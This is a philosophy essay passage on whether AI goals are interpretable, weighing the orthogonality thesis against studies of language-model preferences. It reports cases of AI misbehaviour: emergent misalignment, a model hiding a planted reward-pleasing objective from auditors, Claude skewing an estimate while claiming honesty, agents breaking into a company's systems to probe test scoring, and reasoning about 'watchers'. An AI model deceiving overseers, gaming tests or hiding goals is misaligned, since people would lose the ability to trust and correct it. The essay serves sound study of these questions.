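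When two goals are harder to tell apart, researchers can still choose between them without value charity if the goals predict different behavior. Suppose they find a state in the paperclip AI that could represent either the goal of making paperclips or the goal of satisfying people who need them. They can't tell which by looking at what the state carries information about, because what a system wants often doesn't exist yet. But they can see what the AI does when everyone has enough paperclips. If it keeps making more, the state represents the goal of making paperclips, even if the researchers would find the other goal more sensible. If both readings gave the same predictions in every possible situation, the researchers could use their own values to choose one, but the twin could use its values to choose the other.

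## What current AI systems show

Nobody has built the paperclip AI, but researchers have spent several years trying to work out what existing AI systems believe and want. Most of the systems they study are large language models, which learn to produce text by predicting vast amounts of human writing. These models are therefore poor stand-ins for a mind with no human background, but research on them does show how interpreters handle preferences and goals that they find odd or repugnant.

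### Language agents

If interpretivism is true, some AI systems probably have beliefs and desires already. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the case with language agents, which combine a language model with files that store the agent's observations, plans and goals as English sentences. In 2023, Park and colleagues put a group of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent added what it saw to its memory, used the language model to decide which memories mattered, and planned its day accordingly. One agent, whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little would connect these conversations if the agent didn't want to hold a party.

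The example is relevant to the interpretation premise because the best interpretation of the agent assigns it a goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely only on the part of the principle of charity that calls for interpreting an agent as coherent, and they don't ask whether the interpreter sees any point in the party. If a programmer replaced the party with paperclips and the agent began visiting wire suppliers, the same reasoning would lead us to attribute to it the goal of making paperclips.

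Davidson could reply that the agent would still have many ordinary preferences from the language model that does its planning. The original agent can't settle this, since throwing a Valentine's Day party is a very human goal. That agent is also unusually easy to interpret, because somebody wrote its goal down in English. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this strengthens their case, since even if desires require inner representations, a stored sentence that directly affects what the agent does should count as one. They accept that the agent would lack desires on some theories, such as one on which wanting something requires a disposition to feel pleasure.

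### Consistent preferences with strange contents

Most language models have no file that lists their goals, so an interpreter has to infer their preferences from their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. The researchers then looked for utilities that would explain its choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome $x$ varies randomly around a mean $\mu_x$ with standard deviation $\sigma_x$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

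$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If $x$ has a mean utility of 1, $y$ has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 92 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better these utilities predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also tended to value a situation by its likely consequences, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The larger models therefore did fairly well by Davidson's formal standards.

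Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would apparently trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These exchange rates come from a fitted curve in which the utility of saving $N$ lives is $a \ln N + b$. If two countries' curves have the same $a$, a gap of $2.3a$ between them produces a tenfold exchange rate, because $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$. So if $a$ is fairly small, a slight preference for one country can look like a large difference in how much the model values lives.

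If the results are right, they count against a strict version of the shared-value premise. Mazeika and colleagues call some of the values they found shocking, but still attribute them to the models. The results are compatible with a less strict version, because the models agree with humans about much else. The models generally prefer saving lives to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt. Different models' preferences also become more alike as the models become more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training data. Davidson could therefore say that GPT-4o shares most of our values and is badly wrong about a few.

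GPT-4o may not have the preference between nationalities that Mazeika and colleagues reported. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced GPT-4o to favour one country's people, it ranked the countries unequally, much as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint every time.

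GPT-4o may value all these lives equally, and its forced choices may reflect something else, such as the associations of the countries' names. Or it may have a weak preference that it doesn't express when it can avoid doing so. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found something similar when they asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities on a user's behalf. Several models more often chose the activity they had elsewhere said they preferred, even when they had a tool for choosing randomly. A claim to be neutral is therefore only one piece of evidence. An interpreter would also want to know whether GPT-4o favours any nationality in tasks that don't involve comparing them, such as giving medical advice.

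### Preferences that change with the task

Rewording a question often makes little difference to what a model prefers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models' answers across several wordings of the same prompts. The standard deviation between wordings was about 9 per cent of the average score on a questionnaire in which the models described their own values, and 2.5 per cent when they had to make decisions in concrete scenarios.

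Changing the task makes a much bigger difference. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues on a smaller scale, with 50 outcomes and five models. They presented the same choices alone and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

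The exchange rates were even less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This probably overstates the instability, because a ratio of two utilities can change greatly when one of them is close to zero. But even the rate between money and human lives nearly doubled from one context to another.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that these measurements describe a model in a particular context rather than the model in general. However, they didn't test whether the model's preferences had changed or only its guess about what the user expected. A human ghostwriter would also make different choices for a Reddit post and a school essay, and we wouldn't infer that her own values had changed. An interpreter would have to find out whether the model has preferences apart from those it expresses for a task. If it has none, the best interpretation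 may assign values to the model only as it performs a particular task.

Some models are inconsistent even within a single task. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. If a model had a single ranking and just made random errors, it should sacrifice the athlete over the old woman at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. Chawla and colleagues found violations of this rule that were too large to be random errors, even when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

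Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model combines several consistent rankings. Suppose it answers a third of the time from the ranking A, B, C, a third from B, C, A, and a third from C, A, B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and trace it to the millions of people with incompatible values who wrote the training text.

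But incompatible values can't be the whole explanation, because several models also seemed to combine rankings when they compared the populations of American cities. By the researchers' measure, the small model OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings. Not all models need more than one ranking for moral choices, either. A single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B in the car dilemmas, while the pooled answers of many humans needed the equivalent of two or three.

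*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models choose coherently based on the economic content of their options but are also swayed by features that should make no difference. Models can also be inconsistent when judging what people want. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, she should be indifferent between keeping the lamp and trading it for the clock plus $10. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested judgments of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize a model's account of what a person wants.

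Language models can therefore be hard to interpret, mostly because they are inconsistent rather than because their values are strange. Davidson's principle of coherence would lead us to expect this. The paperclip AI would be easier to interpret in this respect because it always ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A model might consistently choose one outcome over another and still do nothing to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the preferences of seven models, and these predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won a competition. One version of the prompt named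 an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the work without knowing which version had been used.

Work for the preferred outcome won 51 per cent of the comparisons, about what we would expect by chance. The models could do better, since work produced after an explicit appeal for effort won 77 per cent of the time against work produced without one. So the preferences predicted what the models would choose but not how well they would work.

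This matters for the interpretation premise because the models seem to lack the disposition that Smith identifies with desire. The prompt told them that good work would help bring about the outcome, but this didn't make them work any better. An interpreter might conclude that they didn't really want the outcome.

She would first need to rule out other explanations. The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed. In three of the four groups of outcomes, both options involved saving lives, and a surgeon who would rather save a compatriot than a foreigner may operate equally carefully on both. Zhou and Ackerman also found that models did worse work than usual when winning would fund something harmful. This suggests the stated consequences can affect the quality of their work, although the models may just have learned in training to be unhelpful with harmful requests.

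Betley and colleagues describe an experiment that gives better evidence of motivation. They asked models how many spots there are on all living giraffes, and explained that the answer would decide a bet. The user would give money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In one case, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 answered 40 million or less. A summary of the model's reasoning shows its estimate falling from 54 million to 48 million, then 41 million, then 36 million, while it repeatedly claims to be giving its honest view.

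A single falling estimate might have no motive behind it, so the researchers also reversed the bet so that the good cause benefited from a high answer. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side of the threshold helped the good cause. Reversing the bet is like moving the paperclip AI's steel to see whether the AI follows it. The test lets an interpreter attribute a motive that the model denies having, though Betley and colleagues warn that such attributions can be mistaken. They add that a model that shows no bias may not care which cause gets the money. Most people share the motive in this example, but the same test would work for a model that preferred the bad cause.

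### Malicious answers after narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues describe models that turned against widely shared values. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the retrained model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o gave none. The retrained model said that AI should enslave humans and that it would invite leading Nazis to dinner. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model learned to write the same code but didn't become malicious in general.

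This result counts against the moral version of the shared-value premise, as Ludwig's island of sociopaths does. The researchers understood immediately what the malicious answers meant and what sort of character would give them. But hostile values aren't necessarily alien. People have wanted to enslave others throughout history, for familiar motives such as power and revenge, so the model is much more like a film villain than like the paperclip AI.

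The model may not have had a settled goal, since it gave ordinary answers most of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varies across questions. They could partly predict, from a model's internal activity before the narrow training, how well its answers to particular questions would score afterward. This fits the idea that narrow training draws on something the model had already learned, perhaps including the many villains in human writing. If so, the malice is familiar because of the text the models learned from, and we can't infer that every hostile mind would be as easy to recognize.

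### A planted goal

A model whose goal hardly any human would hold is a better test of whether interpreters can identify goals they don't share. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The researchers invented 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and trained a language model on documents that presented these quirks as real. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of them. The model learned to put chocolate in dishes where it didn't belong, and it usually hid its objective when asked.

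Four teams of researchers tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing what their colleagues had done. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's internal workings and its training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. The successful teams did not have to see anything good in pleasing a reward model to discover that the model was doing this.

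The model also exploited quirks that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. The goal of pleasing reward models explains this, whereas the objection that the model had only picked up a list of bad habits doesn't. A stronger objection is that the goal isn't very alien. We are familiar with students who write whatever the examiner likes, even if no student has ever wanted to please a reward model. The training documents also described the quirks in plain English, so the teams that could search those documents already had all the concepts they needed.

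The fourth team, which failed, lacked access to the training data and the model's internal workings, not values in common with the model. Its failure supports the idea that an interpreter's success depends on her evidence. It also shows that a system may be able to conceal a goal from someone who can only observe its behaviour in conversation.

### The motive for an attack

Investigators sometimes have to attribute motives to AI systems after something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, conducted a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

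Wanting the answers and wanting to understand the scoring system can lead to many of the same actions, such as breaking in. But an agent that wanted only the answers would have no reason to keep studying the scoring system once it had them, while one that wanted to understand the scoring might ignore a file of answers. The agent's written reasoning can also help distinguish the motives, if there is reason to think it reflects what the agent is doing.

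The conclusion doesn't establish what the agents ultimately wanted. They may have wanted to understand the scoring only to get a high score, and wanted a high score only because training had rewarded it. METR's cautious wording is appropriate because a large group of agents may not all have the same motive. Still, anyone who has taken an exam can easily understand both explanations, so we learn little from this case about agents whose motives would be completely new to us.

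### Reasoning in unfamiliar words

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives interpreters evidence that Quine's linguist lacked. This reasoning isn't always easy to read. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on a project to train models not to break rules secretly. Some of the reasoning they examined, especially from OpenAI's model o3, used ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "watchers" in unusual ways, sometimes in passages that barely made sense.

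An interpreter can treat the model's odd words as a small problem of radical interpretation. If "watchers" keeps appearing when the model considers whether someone is checking its work, the word may refer to the people or programs that monitor the model. She can test this by telling the model that nobody is monitoring it and seeing whether the word disappears. But some of the odd words may not mean anything, and then she would be looking for a pattern that isn't there.

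The difficulty here is working out what the text means, and a model with ordinary goals could write in the same way. This difficulty might get worse if models came to reason in ways that no English sentence captures. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers suggests that a complete log of an AI's thoughts might need new notation for such cases, and that even this might express them imperfectly. Readable reasoning is not always reliable either, as Claude's claims to be honest about the giraffes show.

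### What human text supplies

All these systems learned from human writing, so they share many concepts with the people who interpret them, even where their goals differ. The model that puts chocolate in everything has the same concept of chocolate as a cook who objects. GPT-4o can rank American and Japanese lives only because it can tell Americans from Japanese people. These systems therefore easily meet Davidson's requirement that an interpreter and an agent think about largely the same objects.

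Language models may share our concepts less fully than they appear to. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model gave some advice that fit the change, such as flying to Rome to see the tower. But when given the start of a sentence about a tower in Rome, it didn't complete it with the Eiffel Tower. It also handled "cheese" and the French word "fromage" quite separately, as if it had learned facts about words rather than the things they stand for. The model was small by current standards, and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows that a system that uses our words doesn't necessarily have our concepts.

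The models probably also learn many human values from human text, which limits what the studies can show about the claim that an agent must share most of our values. A defender of that claim can point out that GPT-4o prefers saving lives to losing money, that Claude favors giving the donation to the good cause, and that even the malicious model usually answers normally. None of these models has only alien goals, so none is a counterexample. The studies do count against a different claim, that we can't attribute a particular goal unless we can see the point of it.

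A proper test of the premise would require a system that had never learned from human data and that pursued a goal nobody had chosen for it. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, meets the first condition because it learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. But humans wrote the rules and decided what counted as winning, so they knew the program's goal in advance.

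## Whether a system nobody can interpret would be safe

Suppose a machine has never learned from human data, plans brilliantly, and pursues nothing that any person values. Someone who accepts both premises of the argument against the paperclip AI must conclude that this machine isn't an agent and doesn't want anything. That is reassuring only if a system without beliefs and desires couldn't do what the paperclip AI does.

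### Powerful processes without beliefs or desires

Bostrom allows for such systems when he explains how the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and beliefs alone can move someone to act. In one of his cases, engineers build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly does what beliefs and desires do in humans. We could learn little about this system from a theory of how human beliefs produce motives. Bostrom suggests "optimization process" as a more neutral name for it.

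He still uses some language of desire when he adds that engineers would have to be able to make the system "motivated to pursue any given final goal". An interpretivist can reasonably ask how something without desires could be motivated. But we can restate the orthogonality thesis without mentioning motives, goals or agents, as the claim that a powerful process could steer toward more or less any outcome. A process steers toward an outcome if, from many different starting points, it makes that outcome much more likely than it would otherwise be.

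Arbital describes a paperclip maximizer that fits this version of the thesis. The machine answers only factual questions, namely how many paperclips would result from a given action and which action would lead to the most. If $N$ is the number of paperclips, it takes the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[N \mid a],$$

which is the action with the highest expected number. At no point does the machine judge that paperclips are good or that people are worthless. If it takes somebody apart for her atoms, it isn't disagreeing with her about the value of human life, because it never considers the matter.

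An engineer could make the same machine steer toward thumbtacks by changing what it counts. Suppose one plan would produce 5,000 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, and another 200 paperclips and 4,000 thumbtacks. The machine picks the first plan if it counts paperclips and the second if it counts thumbtacks. It can use the same methods in either case to predict what each plan would produce.

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. One is a goal that no process can achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. Arbital also excludes goals that specify how a system has to think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. Neither exception depends on whether humans find the outcome appealing.

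Interpretivism doesn't contradict the restated thesis, because it is about what it takes to have beliefs and desires, and the restated thesis attributes neither. Showing that no physical process could steer toward certain outcomes would require an argument from physics or computer science. Arbital makes a similar point about philosophers who define "intelligence" so that only systems with reasonable goals have it. Their definition may exclude the paperclip maximizer, but it doesn't make the machine any less powerful. An interpretivist could object that he is explaining what our ordinary concept of an agent requires, not inventing a definition. Even if his explanation is correct, we can't use it to predict how many paperclips the machine will make.

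### Two senses of "intelligence" and two senses of "agent"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for worrying about AI relies on an ambiguity. They reconstruct the case from two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They think both premises are true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence doesn't follow.

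Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories, such a machine can realize that it will lose if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but it never realizes that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on what it can realize is arbitrary.

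Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. The Go machine can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but for this machine "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If the killing leaves the number of wins unchanged, the claim that it has negative utility is false, and a superintelligence will reject it as it will any other false claim. Häggström recognizes that a believer in objective moral truths would deny that "negative utility" has to mean this.

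The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it then switched goals, its goal had never simply been to maximize paperclips. He takes an AI's goal to be whatever the AI acts toward achieving.

In this looser sense of "goal", an agent is anything that acts toward some outcome. For an interpretivist who accepts value charity, an agent is a system to which someone can correctly attribute beliefs and largely familiar values. The comforting version of the interpretivist argument seems to use both senses:

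1. Nothing that lacks our values is an agent.
2. Only an agent could pursue an outcome at our expense.
3. So nothing that lacks our values could pursue an outcome at our expense.

Given the interpretivist's premises, the first step is true in his sense of "agent", but the second is plausible only if "agent" covers anything that steers toward an outcome. No single sense of the word makes both steps plausible, so the argument fails for the kind of reason Müller and Cannon give against the case for worrying.

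Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. They leave open whether a superintelligent AI with no motivation would threaten humanity's existence.

An interpretivist could try to repair the second step by adapting the argument that a machine able to escape human control would need such broad intelligence that it could probably reflect on its goals too. Perhaps any machine able to steer the world would similarly have to be something we could interpret.

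### Whether a powerful system must be interpretable

There are probably few systems that are powerful in many different situations but impossible to interpret. A press that stamps out paperclips stops when the wire runs out. To keep making paperclips through a flood, a power cut and a steel shortage, a machine has to adapt its actions to each problem. Its behaviour then has a pattern, because "it does whatever leads to more paperclips" is much shorter than a list of everything it does. By Dennett's standard, an observer who can use this description to predict what the machine does has found a goal.

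Each new situation in which the machine makes the right move also adds evidence that it has this goal, so a machine that can survive more kinds of trouble should be easier to interpret.

This argument from effectiveness is fairly convincing, but it doesn't help the argument against the paperclip AI. An observer can attribute the goal of making paperclips to the AI without valuing paperclips herself, so anyone who keeps the shared-value premise has to reject her interpretation and count the AI as a clear example of a powerful system that nobody can correctly interpret. Anyone who gives up the premise can accept her interpretation, but then the AI is an agent that wants only paperclips. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases.

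The argument also doesn't show that an observer could understand how the machine gets its results. A beginner at chess can predict that a strong program will beat her, but not which moves it will make. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI that makes maps and keeps redesigning its own methods, until its maps follow no geometry familiar to us and nobody can translate them. If this AI used the maps to deliver parcels, we could see that the parcels arrived at the right houses and still be unable to read the maps. If a system steered toward something we had no concept of, we might not even recognize the result.

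### Minds that do not divide into beliefs and values

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis doubt that a mind has separate parts for predicting and valuing, and think that becoming more intelligent tends to change both. For example, a machine that learns a lot of physics may no longer find "paperclip" a natural category. It may have to decide whether a loop of carbon atoms counts as a paperclip, or whether two clips that have rusted together still count as two. How it decides may depend on how it thinks, and the decision changes what it makes. On this view, minds change their values as they learn but don't all end up with the same ones.

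The critics also point out that an agent's choices may not reveal where its beliefs end and its values begin. Suppose a machine is deciding whether to store wire in case of a strike. An interpreter might say that it thinks a strike has a probability of 0.2, and that the stored wire is worth 100 to it in a strike and 10 otherwise. The expected value of storing the wire is then

$$0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 10 = 28.$$

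Another interpreter might put the probability at 0.5 and the two values at 40 and 16, which gives

$$0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 16 = 28.$$

If the second interpreter multiplies the value of every outcome with a strike by 0.4 and the value of every outcome without one by 1.6, the two interpreters will agree about the expected value of every plan. As with the two levers, charity about beliefs can settle the disagreement if the machine has good evidence, here about how often strikes happen, but otherwise there may be no answer.

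Minds of this kind don't seem to be a counterexample to the argument from effectiveness. Human brains don't appear to divide neatly into beliefs and values either, and people often change what they value after an argument or a book, yet we interpret one another all the time. Dennett's interpreter doesn't need to find separate parts inside a system, though she may have to revise her interpretation as the system learns. Her predictions might then be accurate for a month and useless after ten years. This would be a serious problem for anyone planning to live alongside the system, and it gives no reason to expect the system's values to move closer to ours.

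### Harm without goals

An epidemic can kill millions of people, although a virus has no beliefs or desires. Treating the virus as if it wanted to spread gives a few correct predictions, for example that variants which evade people's immunity will become more common. But a virus does harm by copying itself, which doesn't involve choosing means to an end. It can't hold off spreading until a government relaxes its precautions, or sabotage the factory that makes the vaccine.

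A defender of the argument from effectiveness could answer that this is why people can often bring epidemics under control. A virus can adapt to countermeasures only through mutation and selection, whereas the paperclip AI could anticipate them. This is a good answer, but it shows that the argument applies only to systems that can overcome many different obstacles. Some processes lack this ability and still do enormous harm because conditions happen to suit them, and a simple computer program that copies itself onto every machine it can reach might do the same.

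### Failures that follow no pattern

An AI system could also be powerful because it does most things well, and do harm when it makes a mistake. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models that fail are consistently pursuing the wrong thing or just behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks over and over, usually at least 30 times, and divided the error into two parts:

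$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define the incoherence of a model's errors as the variance divided by the total error. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

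A model can score high for incoherence without usually behaving erratically. Suppose a model writes a program 30 times, and each version has to pass one test. The measure that Hägele and colleagues use for programming would give the following results.

| Times it passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
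| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The model that passes 27 times has the most incoherent errors, although it is nearly always right. An interpreter would find it easier to understand than a reader of the table might expect, because most of what it does makes sense.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, 500 software problems, and questions such as whether the model would object to being disconnected. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

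However, long reasoning may be a sign of incoherence rather than its cause. With a larger reasoning budget, every model except Sonnet 4 became slightly less incoherent.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy, and Llama 3 models didn't follow it. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. This suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it over many steps.

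Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This partly supports the argument from effectiveness. A machine whose actions become more erratic with every step won't get far with a ten-year plan, so one that could carry out such a plan would have to be fairly consistent. Averaging several attempts can improve consistency. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each contribute 0.2 to the error, averaging eight attempts cuts the variance to 0.025 and the incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, from 0.5 to about 0.11. But a machine acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first.

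The study also suggests that being able to interpret a system may not help us understand the harm it does. An AI that controls the valves in a chemical plant might make a sensible choice 9,999 times out of 10,000 and an arbitrary one otherwise. An interpreter could correctly say that it wants to run the plant safely, but this wouldn't help her predict or explain an explosion caused by an arbitrary choice.

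The paperclip AI would fail differently, departing from what its makers wanted in the same direction every time, so nearly all of its error would be bias. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only on tasks with a known target, and they believe training had not given their models a seriously mistaken target for these tasks. They worry that if developers train models toward the wrong objective, bias would come to dominate their error as the models improve. Their results are a reason to think that systems like the paperclip AI are less likely than people once assumed, but they don't show that such systems are impossible.

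### Four cases

Whether anyone can interpret a system is one question, and whether the system is powerful enough to change the world greatly is another. There are therefore four possible cases:

| | Powerful | Not powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can interpret it | An army; the paperclip AI, if interpretation doesn't require shared values | A mouse looking for cheese |
| Nobody can interpret it | An epidemic; the paperclip AI, if interpretation does require shared values | A triangle that moves at random |

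The paperclip AI appears twice because its row depends on whether one accepts the shared-value premise. Accepting the premise moves the AI from the top row to the bottom row but leaves it in the same column. Showing that the AI is harmless would require moving it to the right, and neither of the interpretivist's premises does this.

The two entries in the bottom left are quite different, though. Nobody can find a useful set of reasons behind an epidemic, but an interpretivist who denies that the paperclip AI wants anything can still predict it by pretending that it wants paperclips. The pretence will be as useful to him as the belief is to someone who holds it. The practical question, then, is whether people can find the pattern in a system's behaviour, whatever they call it.

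### What people lose if they can't find the pattern

If the engineer at the paperclip factory knows what the AI steers toward, she can predict that it will move its steel away from a flood even if there has never been one. Otherwise, she can only look for similar past events, and there may not be any.

She also can't bargain with a system if she doesn't know what to offer. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures a paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip the captor can find. If it obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximizer works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal. The captor could make this offer only because it had read the maximizer's final goal in its source code.

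Deterrence requires the same sort of knowledge. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 50,000 extra paperclips by robbing a wire depot, and the police would destroy a million of its paperclips if they caught it. It should leave the depot alone if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 5 per cent, since $0.05 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 50{,}000$. Prison would deter it only to the extent that it interrupted production. Even an agent we understand well may not give in to threats. Häggström notes that his ultimatum would apparently fail against an agent that follows functional decision theory, a recent and controversial theory meant partly to protect agents from this kind of blackmail.

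It would also be hard to hold the system responsible for what it did. Müller and Cannon describe two conditions that philosophers usually place on responsibility. One concerns what the agent should have known when it acted, and the other requires it to be responsive to reasons for and against the action, including moral ones. If nobody could interpret a system, we couldn't tell whether it met either condition. Courts could still hold its makers or owners responsible, as they might after a dam collapses. The paperclip AI would be hard to hold responsible even if we could interpret it perfectly. It knows what it is doing and responds to any reason that affects the supply of paperclips, but it isn't responsive to moral reasons as such.

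Finally, people might not know whether the system had any interests of its own. If its interests depend on what it wants, people couldn't tell whether turning it off would go against those interests. If interests depend on the ability to suffer, evidence about the system's internal workings might help. But much of our ordinary evidence of suffering also relies on interpretation. We think a dog is in pain partly because we interpret its movements as trying to get away from whatever is hurting it. People might therefore mistreat a system that mattered, or make sacrifices for one that didn't.

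### Prediction and limits without interpretation

People can often predict what a system will do from how it works, without attributing reasons to it. For example, suppose each person with a disease infects two others. Starting from one case, there will be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ new cases in the tenth round of infections. If health officials reduce infectious contacts by 60 per cent, each person infects 0.8 others on average, and the expected number of new cases in the tenth round is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.1.

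Engineers can run a program many times in simulated situations and count its failures. If 1,000 independent runs produce no accident, the engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that the accident rate is below 0.3 per cent under the same conditions. The test doesn't justify the same confidence about conditions they haven't simulated, where knowing the system's reasons would help most.

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict a superintelligence, and some of them may work even if it has no beliefs or desires. If its designers were competent, we can expect it to do what they designed it to do. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited human motives. We can also expect it to acquire whatever is useful for almost any purpose, and even a process without desires would need energy and materials. An observer who can't interpret the machine may still be able to interpret its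 designers. Cappelen and Dever similarly suggest that we might be able to translate an AI with no desires of its own by considering how it serves our desires. Neither method would help much with a machine that had stopped doing what its designers wanted.

People can also limit what a system is able to affect. If the paperclip AI has one tonne of steel and each paperclip weighs a gram, it can make at most a million paperclips, whatever its goal. But the engineer has to be right about how much steel it can reach. There may be several more tonnes in the factory beams and another in her car outside. If she knows that the machine steers toward paperclips, she will at least think to check the car. If she doesn't know what it steers toward, she has to guard everything it could reach.
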